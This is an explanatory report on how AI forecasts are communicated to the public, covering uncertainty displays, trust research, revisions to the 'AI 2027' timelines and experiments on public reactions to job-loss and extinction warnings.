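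The two versions differed less in their median dates, where Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference (p = 0.88) after fitting a curve to each person's answers. The 17-year gap in the other survey may therefore not carry over to every question about AI. The curves in that survey also left out the possibility of "never", because Grace and colleagues used a type of curve that always reaches 100% eventually.

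For the public, a forecast that gives the chance of an event by a fixed year is probably more useful than a median date. A student starting a three-year course wants to know the chance that AI will be able to do the work she is training for by the time she graduates, and she can't get that from a median of 2033. A fixed-year forecast also allows for the possibility that the event never happens. Giving two dates, such as "40% by 2030 and 55% by 2035", gives some idea of how the chance rises over time.

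### Ranges, bars and cones

The easiest way to show a range is to write it out. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (Garro, Wisbar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 workshop where one of 11 data journalists suggested writing the average first, then the range in brackets. The researchers had earlier looked through about 900 articles from 17 news outlets and found only 75 charts that showed uncertainty. The journalists attributed this to the extra work, the risk that readers would misunderstand, and the need for a clear message.

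Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested written ranges against charts in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. People decided when to leave for a bus whose arrival time was uncertain, and earned rewards for good decisions. Some saw only a predicted time, while others also saw a written range or a chart. How well the written range worked depended on which interval the researchers gave. The charts did better, which suggests that a written range is a reasonable minimum but not the best option for someone with a decision to make.

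An interval bar is a line from the low end of a range to the high end. Some viewers don't realise that it shows uncertainty, a mistake that Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call the deterministic construal error. For example, people have taken a bar around a predicted temperature to be the day's high and low. A reader could similarly think that a bar from 45.5% to 61% means that the share of people in work will swing between those figures.

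Other viewers treat the ends of the bar as hard limits. *Uncertainty Visualization*, a review by Padilla, Kay and Hullman (2020), reports that people reading maps of natural disasters take the area inside a contour line to be dangerous and places just outside it to be safe. Errors in reading intervals persisted even after extensive instruction. Someone who sees an 80% interval of 2029 to 2045 for an AI timeline may therefore conclude that 2046 is impossible.

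A shaded band joins up the intervals for each year. A well-known example is the US National Hurricane Center's "cone of uncertainty". Forecasters set its width from five years of past forecast tracks, so that the storm's centre has about a 66% chance of staying inside. The cone widens because forecasts get less certain further ahead. Experiments in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* found that people could mistake the cone's width for the size of the storm. People understood the probabilities better when they saw many possible tracks, but they gave too much weight to any single track that crossed the place they were judging.

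Charts of AI's effects often widen over time, like the cone on a hurricane forecast map. HCAMag drew the economists' range for labor force participation as a shaded band and titled the chart "The Participation Cliff", although the forecast fall takes more than 20 years. Readers might mistake a widening band for growing harm rather than growing uncertainty. This concern is extrapolated from hurricane forecasts, and researchers do not seem to have tested it with AI forecasts.

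### Curves and dots

A cumulative curve plots the running total of probability, so a reader can find 2035 and read off the chance by then. In the bus experiment, these curves did nearly as well as the best display. They suit timelines because a reader can use one line to find either the chance by a given year or the year by which the chance reaches a given level. The most likely year is harder to find because it is where the curve is steepest. A line that only rises may also look alarming. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* found that charts of cumulative deaths made people feel more at risk, while weekly figures from the same data had mixed effects. Those charts showed deaths, so they are only weak evidence about how people react to probability curves.

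The best display in the bus experiment was a quantile dot plot, in which every dot represents an equal chance. In a plot of 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance, so a reader can find a probability by counting dots. Fernandes and colleagues report that people who saw 50 dots earned on average 97% of the best possible payoff, compared with about 92% for people who saw only a predicted time. The dot-plot group's results also varied less from one decision to the next.

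Dot plots have done well in other studies too. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), a review, describes an experiment in which people estimated probabilities more accurately from dots than from a density plot, a smooth curve that is highest over the most likely values. *MetaExplorer* (2023) cites several evaluations that found dots better than intervals for drawing conclusions from data.

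The drawback of dot plots is that few people have seen one before. In a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people found the dots fuzzier than a smooth hill-shaped curve. In a second pilot, the researchers explained the dots first, and people then found them more concrete. A newspaper would therefore need a line such as "Each dot is a 1 in 20 chance". The bus results may also overstate the benefit for AI forecasts, because people in that experiment made the same kind of decision 40 times and could learn from the results, which people choosing a career cannot do.

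### Scenarios with probabilities attached

A forecaster can also divide the future into a few named stories and give each a chance. Karger and colleagues' three scenarios make a compact table:

| AI progress by 2030 | Average chance, according to economists | Adults working or seeking work in 2050 (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14% | 55.0% |

A conditional forecast shows what the outcome depends on, which a single figure can't do. The forecasting platform Metaculus announced that its forecasters expect US employment to fall by about 3% by 2035, while the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3%. The announcement gives no range, even though one of the platform's forecasters expects a fall of roughly 11% after counting people who give up looking for work. Metaculus also asks conditional questions, including what would happen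 if AI stopped improving.

Critics of scenarios say that people remember a vivid story and forget its probability. Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, which is illogical because relations are suspended in every case where both events happen.

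The rapid scenario has many such details, including AI that writes prize-worthy books and robots that can work in any home. Each detail makes the scenario easier to imagine but less likely to come true in full. Karger and colleagues asked forecasters only which scenario would best match the future. But those whose expectations differed from the descriptions mostly expected faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics, and none of the three scenarios describes that combination well.

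HCAMag's headline, which dropped the 14%, is an example. But if a report leaves out the scenarios and gives only the economists' overall median for 2050, 58.3%, readers won't learn that the economists consider a much larger fall possible. A sensible compromise is to describe all the scenarios at similar length and include the chance each time a scenario is named, as in "rapid progress (14%)". It is unclear whether readers would still remember the 14% a week later.

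### One forecast as text and as dots

The economists' median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 in the rapid scenario was 55%, with an 80% interval from 45.5% to 61%. Each of the three figures is the median of 60 economists' answers. As text, the forecast could read:

"Economists see a 14% chance that AI will surpass people at most tasks by 2030. If it does, they expect about 55% of adults to be working or seeking work in 2050, down from 62% in early 2026, and the typical economist sees an 80% chance that the share will be between 45.5% and 61%."

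As 20 dots on a line from 40% to 65%, it looks like this:

| Part of the line | Chance | Dots | Approximate positions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45.5% | 10% | 2 | 40, 44 |
| 45.5% to 55% | 40% | 8 | 46, 48, 49, 51, 52, 53, 54, 55 |
| 55% to 61% | 40% | 8 | 55, 56, 56, 57, 58, 59, 59, 60 |
| Above 61% | 10% | 2 | 62, 64 |

The published figures determine how many dots fall in each part, but not their exact positions, because three numbers do not fix a whole distribution. The positions here assume that each side of the median is half of a bell curve, stretched to fit the 9.5-point gap below the median and the 6-point gap above it. Each dot sits in the middle of its 5% slice of the distribution.

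The dots show that the forecast stretches further down than up. Readers can also use them to estimate a probability that the text doesn't give. Five dots are below 50%, so the chance that fewer than half of adults will be working or seeking work is about 25%. Assuming a different shape for the distribution could change that figure by several percentage points.

The editor also has to choose the right range. Karger and colleagues' results include four for this one forecast:

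| Range | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 50% to 59% | How far the median best guess might move with a different sample of economists (a 95% confidence interval) |
| 50% to 60% | The middle half of the economists' best guesses |
| 45.5% to 61% | The typical economist's 80% interval |
| 44.8% to 64.7% | The 80% interval after pooling every economist's whole distribution |

The first two ranges describe the economists' best guesses, and the last two describe the future. Printing "50% to 59%" would make the economists seem much surer than they are. Readers often make this mistake on their own. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* cites a study in which 95% confidence intervals misled people more than intervals for the outcome itself. The pooled range is the widest because it includes disagreement between economists. Karger and colleagues caution that it is not necessarily more accurate, since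 pooling well-calibrated forecasts in this way can produce a poorly calibrated result.

Whichever version the editor uses, the 14% belongs in the chart's title. The two lowest dots stand for a 10% chance *within* the rapid scenario. The chance that AI progress is rapid and participation then falls below 45.5% is much smaller:

14% × 10% = 1.4%

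## Does admitting uncertainty, disagreement or error cost experts trust?

An economist who publishes a range of 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation is admitting that she doesn't know what will happen. Scientists and journalists often leave out such ranges because they fear readers will see them as a sign of incompetence. It is harder still for AI forecasters to admit that they disagree with one another and that some of their past forecasts were badly wrong. Most research on how audiences react to such admissions concerns official statistics and COVID-19.

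### A range costs less trust than a vague caveat

To find out whether the fear is justified, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest read the estimate and a caveat that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7:

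| | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Only the caveat lowered trust significantly. In the researchers' first four experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a caveat lowered it by 0.55. A reader shown the plain estimate would therefore trust the number more than a reader shown the range about 54% of the time, and more than a reader shown the caveat about 65% of the time. The range hardly changed trust in the source, while the caveat lowered it by 0.21 standard deviations.

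A caveat may do more damage because it sets no limit on how wrong the number could be. But readers paid little attention to the limits they were given. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range barely changed how uncertain the number seemed, as did replacing "somewhat higher or lower" with "slightly" or "a lot". If people read AI forecasts the same way, they will notice that a forecast with an 80% interval of 2029 to 2045 is uncertain, but may not see it as much more uncertain than one with an interval of 2033 to 2035.

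Trust also depends on how the uncertainty is worded. In the third experiment, a news story reported that UK unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" in brackets did not significantly lower trust in the number, but adding the equivalent "±99,000" did. Giving the range without the 116,000 also lowered trust. The word "estimated" did not, but only because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty. In the fourth experiment, which was about migration, the ± version did not significantly lower trust.

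In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website in October 2019, some readers saw that the unemployment rate had risen to "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and others saw only the 3.9%. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not significantly change readers' trust in it or in the statisticians.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people in 12 countries. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, and a caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat lowered trust in the source. In their second study, 2,309 British adults saw either an estimate of daily deaths for the past week or a forecast for the coming week. Adding a range had no significant effect on trust in either case, even though the forecast's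 range was wide (371 to 1,081 deaths around an estimate of 591).

Other research on forecasts is mixed. In 11 experiments that Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported in 2018, people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" about uncertain events, but not of advisers who gave ranges or probabilities. But Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found in 2020 that Americans who read a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than those who read a single number. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of people in earlier studies saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

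These results support printing the range next to an AI forecast, but they come from easier cases. Readers could check a forecast of next week's deaths a week later, but they would have to wait decades to check one for 2050. The sources in the experiments were mostly statisticians and civil servants, not leaders of AI companies, in whom three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust. People who distrust an AI executive might see his range as an attempt to avoid blame.

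A small loss of trust in the number may also be the right reaction, because a rough guess about 2050 deserves less trust than last month's unemployment rate. It would be worse for people to lose trust in an expert for admitting that a forecast is a rough guess, but giving a range rarely caused this.

### Unsure economists are not divided economists

In a 2020 review, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice separated technical uncertainty, such as error ranges and probabilities, from disagreement among experts. Technical uncertainty mostly had neutral or positive effects on audiences, while disagreement mostly had negative ones. In 2014, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced public support for environmental policy. Readers can see from a range that the question is hard, but a dispute may make them think that some of the experts are incompetent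 or biased.

A journalist can therefore do harm by presenting uncertainty as disagreement, and AI job forecasts make that easy. In May 2026 the Clark Center for Global Markets, part of the University of Chicago's business school, asked a panel of US economists whether AI would substantially increase unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). These shares are weighted by the economists' confidence in their answers.

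"Most economists unsure whether AI will raise unemployment" would be a more accurate headline for this poll than "Economists split over AI unemployment" or "Economists doubt AI will raise unemployment". The "split" headline is misleading because most of the panel took neither side. It also creates false balance, since the economists who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by more than two to one. The "doubt" headline creates a false consensus, because only a quarter of the panel said they disagreed. The "unsure" headline also fits Karger and colleagues' finding that economists' own uncertainty accounts for more of the spread in their forecasts than their disagreements do.

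More than half of the panel agreed that AI would reduce the earning potential of many high-skilled workers, and only 13% disagreed. Nearly 70% agreed that AI would make the returns to education substantially more uncertain. Saying "economists don't know what AI will do to work" would therefore go too far in the other direction. For a student choosing a degree, the answers about earnings and education may matter more than the one about unemployment.

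Quoting one expert from each side can mislead readers about how much experts agree, even when the readers also see an accurate count. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many experts were on each side of various issues. Some people also read a comment from one expert on each side, and they were worse at distinguishing issues on which experts largely agreed from issues on which they were split. A reporter covering the Clark Center poll should therefore avoid quoting only one economist who agrees and one who disagrees, because those two groups together make up about a third of the panel. A more representative choice would be Aaron Edlin of the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote that it was too early to know, and that past innovations had not raised unemployment but this one might.

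Extinction forecasts are different, because the experts really do disagree. In the project that brought worried and sceptical forecasters together, one group ended at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Combining the two into one number gives very different results depending on the method:

Ordinary average: (20% + 0.12%) ÷ 2 ≈ 10%

Geometric mean: √(20% × 0.12%) ≈ 1.5%

Neither group believes 10% or 1.5%, so a communicator should give both groups' estimates and briefly explain that they differ partly over whether people could keep control of advanced AI. But the researchers chose participants for their opposing views, so the project cannot show how common each view is among experts. A broad survey is better for that. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 5%, which puts a typical researcher in neither camp.

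### The year in the title of "AI 2027"

In April 2025 a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity. Many readers took the title as a prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median estimates were later. The launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, did have the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

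AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates of two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks:

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

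So when the scenario came out, neither man thought such AI was more likely than not to exist by the end of 2027. They then moved their dates later by about two and a half to three and a half years.

The press reported Kokotajlo's revised forecast as a retreat. The Irish Examiner ran a Guardian article, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which reported that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". He had changed his forecast of when AI would be able to code by itself and speed up its own development, and the destruction of humanity was one of two endings to a fictional story. The Independent did quote his own summary, "around 2030", and mentioned that he remained very uncertain.

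The AI Futures Project complained that several news outlets had compared the old most likely year, 2027, with the new median, 2030. That comparison suggests a three-year delay, but Kokotajlo's median had moved only two years, from 2028 to 2030. The group admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. The title AI 2027 also made the journalists' mistake easy, because it gives a single year.

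### The forecast moves back to 2027

The project's dates started moving earlier again in spring 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

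The large change came on 10 November, after the research group METR estimated how fast Anthropic's AI models were improving. METR found that since October 2025 the models' benchmark scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI itself. Of the extra 0.9, then, about 0.7 would come from AI:

1 + (0.9 × 80%) ≈ 1.7

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used the same figure of 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. By this they mean AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers without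 AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The authors openly listed possible reasons why their model had been wrong and said they had reached no strong conclusions. But they titled the post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". "Will happen" makes a likely outcome sound nearly certain, and the title omits the condition about a slowdown. "After all" also suggests that the 2025 scenario had been a firm prediction, which the group had spent months denying.

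Croxton's (2026) *'I was seriously wrong'* reported on 19 November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as the following year. The headline keeps the uncertainty with "may" but puts the admission of error first. Readers who saw both the January and November headlines could easily conclude that AI forecasters keep changing their story.

A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), kept more of the detail. It gave METR's 95% confidence interval for the speed-up (1.5 to 2.8) and the range of figures produced by other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests (1.1 to 2.9). It also reported that the 80% was a subjective guess and that METR had removed some of the supporting evidence from the public version of its report.

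*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other well-known forecasters who shortened their timelines after METR's report, as well as many sceptics. If the forecasters who changed their minds were all reacting to that report, their agreement is mostly one piece of evidence and is weaker than it looks. A journalist should name the report rather than count how many people changed their minds.

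### When changing a forecast is a good sign

A forecaster who never changes her mind is ignoring new evidence. Her changes should also be hard to predict. Suppose she gives a 40% chance that some AI ability will arrive by 2030, and that a research report is due next month. If the report is equally likely to raise her estimate to 60% or lower it to 20%, her current forecast is right:

(50% × 60%) + (50% × 20%) = 40%

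A forecaster who already expects to end up at 60% should say 60% now. A long run of changes in one direction therefore suggests that a forecaster reacts too slowly, although it can also happen by chance. Between 2018 and 2022, Kokotajlo's median only moved earlier, from around 2070 to 2027, though the 2070 figure is a rough reconstruction from another forecast. It has since moved both ways, and the spring 2026 update was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

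Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked their "AI 2027" scenario against events. In February 2026, their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace on measures they could count. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. By November, they thought METR's estimates implied a speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. A reader asking whether "AI 2027" had been right would have received nearly opposite answers in the same year.

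### Experts scored against what happened

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 offers a broader test, because its 169 experts and superforecasters answered many questions with short deadlines. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Both groups had thought that the AI progress that followed was unlikely:

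| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

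These four mistakes are related, because faster general progress would raise all four results at once. The forecasters also expected green hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air to advance faster than either did, so they were not too cautious about all technology.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found the same pattern over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd included his own forecasts, which were also too slow. Exceptions include the forecasters who overshot in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* and Geoffrey Hinton, whose 2016 forecast that AI would soon outdo radiologists was too early.

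If superforecasters are still making the same mistake, their 13% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 is too low. But the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so that mistake doesn't prove that the people most worried about extinction are right.

Telling readers that AI forecasts are worthless would also go too far. Superforecasters and experts were far more accurate than educated members of the public, and the median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. However, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, so it makes sense to print the recent trend, if there is one, next to an expert's forecast.

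### How audiences judge experts who change their minds

Nobody seems to have tested how the public reacts when an AI forecaster revises a predicted date. The nearest evidence comes from Kreps and Kriner's five survey experiments on COVID-19 projections, with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty in the projections sometimes raised support at first, but when the projections later changed, the gain shrank, and in some cases trust in science fell. Admitting uncertainty early may therefore reduce trust somewhat but make a later revision less damaging.

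Warning people that a number is likely to change may do little to reduce their trust in its source. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people read an estimate of UK economic output with the note "this estimate is likely to be revised as updated information becomes available". The note had no effect on trust in the source. Marlene Altenmüller and colleagues found in 2021 that the public saw researchers as more trustworthy when they openly criticised their own work and planned to do better.

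Trust is harder to keep when revising AI forecasts. Statistical offices revise output figures on a schedule and usually by small amounts, and an epidemic forecaster can point to new cases. The AI Futures Project moved its dates by years, twice, in opposite directions. People who dislike the message can use either revision as an excuse to ignore it, and those frightened by the first date may resent the second. Self-criticism may also help forecasters at AI companies less, because people could suspect a commercial motive behind an admission of error or a new date.

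A fair report of a revision compares the same event and the same statistic before and after, and gives the reason for the change. For the November update, it could read:

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. He and his colleagues now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. They changed their forecast mainly because the research group METR estimated that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, though METR calls its estimate of AI's share of the speed-up a guess.

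## Do AI forecasts frighten people or leave them unmoved?

Someone who hears that AI will take half of all entry-level office jobs might believe it, worry about it, or want the government to act, but these reactions don't always go together. Most experiments that showed people AI forecasts or warnings measured beliefs or policy views, and few measured worry. There is therefore less evidence on whether forecasts frighten people than the number of experiments suggests.

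### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the date of a forecast matters, in an experiment summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, and each was given a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group got no timeline.

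Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not raise concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that read a forecast were, when pooled, more concerned about losing jobs to technology than the group that read none, but their policy views were no different. Of the three forecasts, only the one for 2060 significantly raised concern on its own.

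That last result looks odd, but it may come from the size of the groups. If they were equal, each had 610 people. The smallest effects that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, were about:

One date compared with no date: 2.8 × √(1/610 + 1/610) ≈ 0.16

Any date compared with no date: 2.8 × √(1/1,830 + 1/610) ≈ 0.13

(The 2.8 comes from the 80% and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.) If every forecast raised worry by about 0.13, the pooled comparison would probably detect it, while each single comparison could easily miss it. So the 2060 forecast may not have worried people any more than the others did. An effect of this size is small, similar to the loss of trust in a number when a range is printed beside it.

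The title of UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), goes well beyond these results. The experiment compared groups, and a group no more worried than another may still be very worried. People who read a forecast also worried slightly more. The release is inconsistent too, since it reports both that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious and that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry. An accurate title would have been "Nearer AI dates don't make Americans more worried about their jobs."

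Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. Readers who doubted the 2026 date, and so were not alarmed by it, had good reason. A few months earlier, the combined forecast of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave only a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. That is a stricter test than replacing many workers, but a flat statement that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026 still expressed far more confidence than most experts had.

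### A politician's warning

Warnings can change what people want from politicians. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement by a fictional politician who predicted that AI and automation would reduce jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement that promised to promote the technology, or a balanced one that promised both. A control group read no statement.

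In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign a petition on the subject. The table shows, in percentage points, how the statements changed those shares and the share who gave job losses as a reason for their view.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
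| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention to about 71%. The 12-point rise in mentions of job losses is harder to interpret, because people had just read a text about job losses and may have repeated it.

None of the statements significantly changed people's estimates of their own chance of losing a job to technology within five years. This fits the polls in which Americans were much gloomier about the labour market than about their own jobs. A general warning may make people worry more about workers as a whole without making them feel personally threatened.

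The warning made people more likely to agree that politicians should do something, but it raised support for most specific policies little more than the other statements did. All three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for redistribution by similar amounts. The clearest difference between people who read the pessimistic statement and those who read the optimistic one was in support for taxing firms that use robots. Battiston and colleagues' results are therefore closer to Menon and Zhang's than they first appear.

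The effect did not seem to last. About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no significant differences between the groups. But a survey of that size could reliably detect only a gap of about seven points or more between the pessimistic and control groups, which is roughly the whole original effect, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect half as large. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government also happened between the two surveys.

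### Do extinction warnings crowd out other concerns?

Some critics argue that extinction warnings distract from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw no headlines.

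The researchers then asked people to rate what AI was capable of causing, how likely various harms were within ten years, and how big their impact would be. They repeated the main questions in the third experiment, with 4,800 American participants. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
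|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI could cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the starred results remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of 69 tests would come out significant by chance at the usual threshold even if the headlines had no effect.

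Extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only hint that the headlines distracted people from present harms was a drop of 0.42 in the rated impact of those harms, which narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger experiment. After reading the headlines, people still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

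University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes the extinction headlines as amplifying fears. But a person who comes to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe may not be any more afraid.

The experiments also don't test part of the critics' argument. Even if reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about biased software, extinction warnings could still take up a parliamentary committee's limited hearings or a research funder's limited budget. A survey of individual readers would not detect that.

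### What an hour of argument can do

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its co-author Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

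*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

The change in the median makes the event look more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range for their calculations. Moving the median by one range therefore moves it by 20 points, even if few people change their answers. The mean rose by only six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The changes were concentrated among newcomers:

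| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about the arguments before.) The experts' fall comes from two people, so it means little. The rest of the pattern fits the idea that people have less reason to change their views when they hear an argument again. It also fits the project in which worried and sceptical forecasters studied each other's arguments for weeks and hardly changed their minds.

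The attendees had chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title, so they were not a random sample of the public. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 (to a question without the "unimpeded" condition). There was no control group, and some attendees may have felt social pressure to give a higher number after the talk. Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the paper, also had an interest in the result.

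People who raise their estimates have not necessarily moved closer to the evidence. Confidence also rose, with the largest gain, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, among people who had known little. Because informed forecasters disagree so widely on this question, a newcomer who leaves an hour-long event with a higher estimate and more confidence may be worse calibrated than when she arrived.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, also found that one session could change people's views. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects public perceptions of it, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could shift opinions at all, they gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms, and analysed the answers of the 97 who passed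 a comprehension test.

After reading the packet, people saw AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to measure the strength of the evidence, finding that the answers on society were about 147,000 times more likely if the packet had an effect than if it had none, and those on testing were 37 times more likely. Bayes factors don't measure how far opinions moved, so the larger figure doesn't mean that people changed their minds dramatically.

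The packet did not change people's views on whether AI would replace human workers. The data were seven times more likely if it had no effect than if it had one. The evidence was inconclusive on whether it changed their views about humans losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues asked everyone one set of questions about control and safety testing before the reading and a different set after it, so some of the apparent fall in confidence in testing could come from the change in questions rather than the packet. The result on society does not have this problem, because people answered the same question both times.

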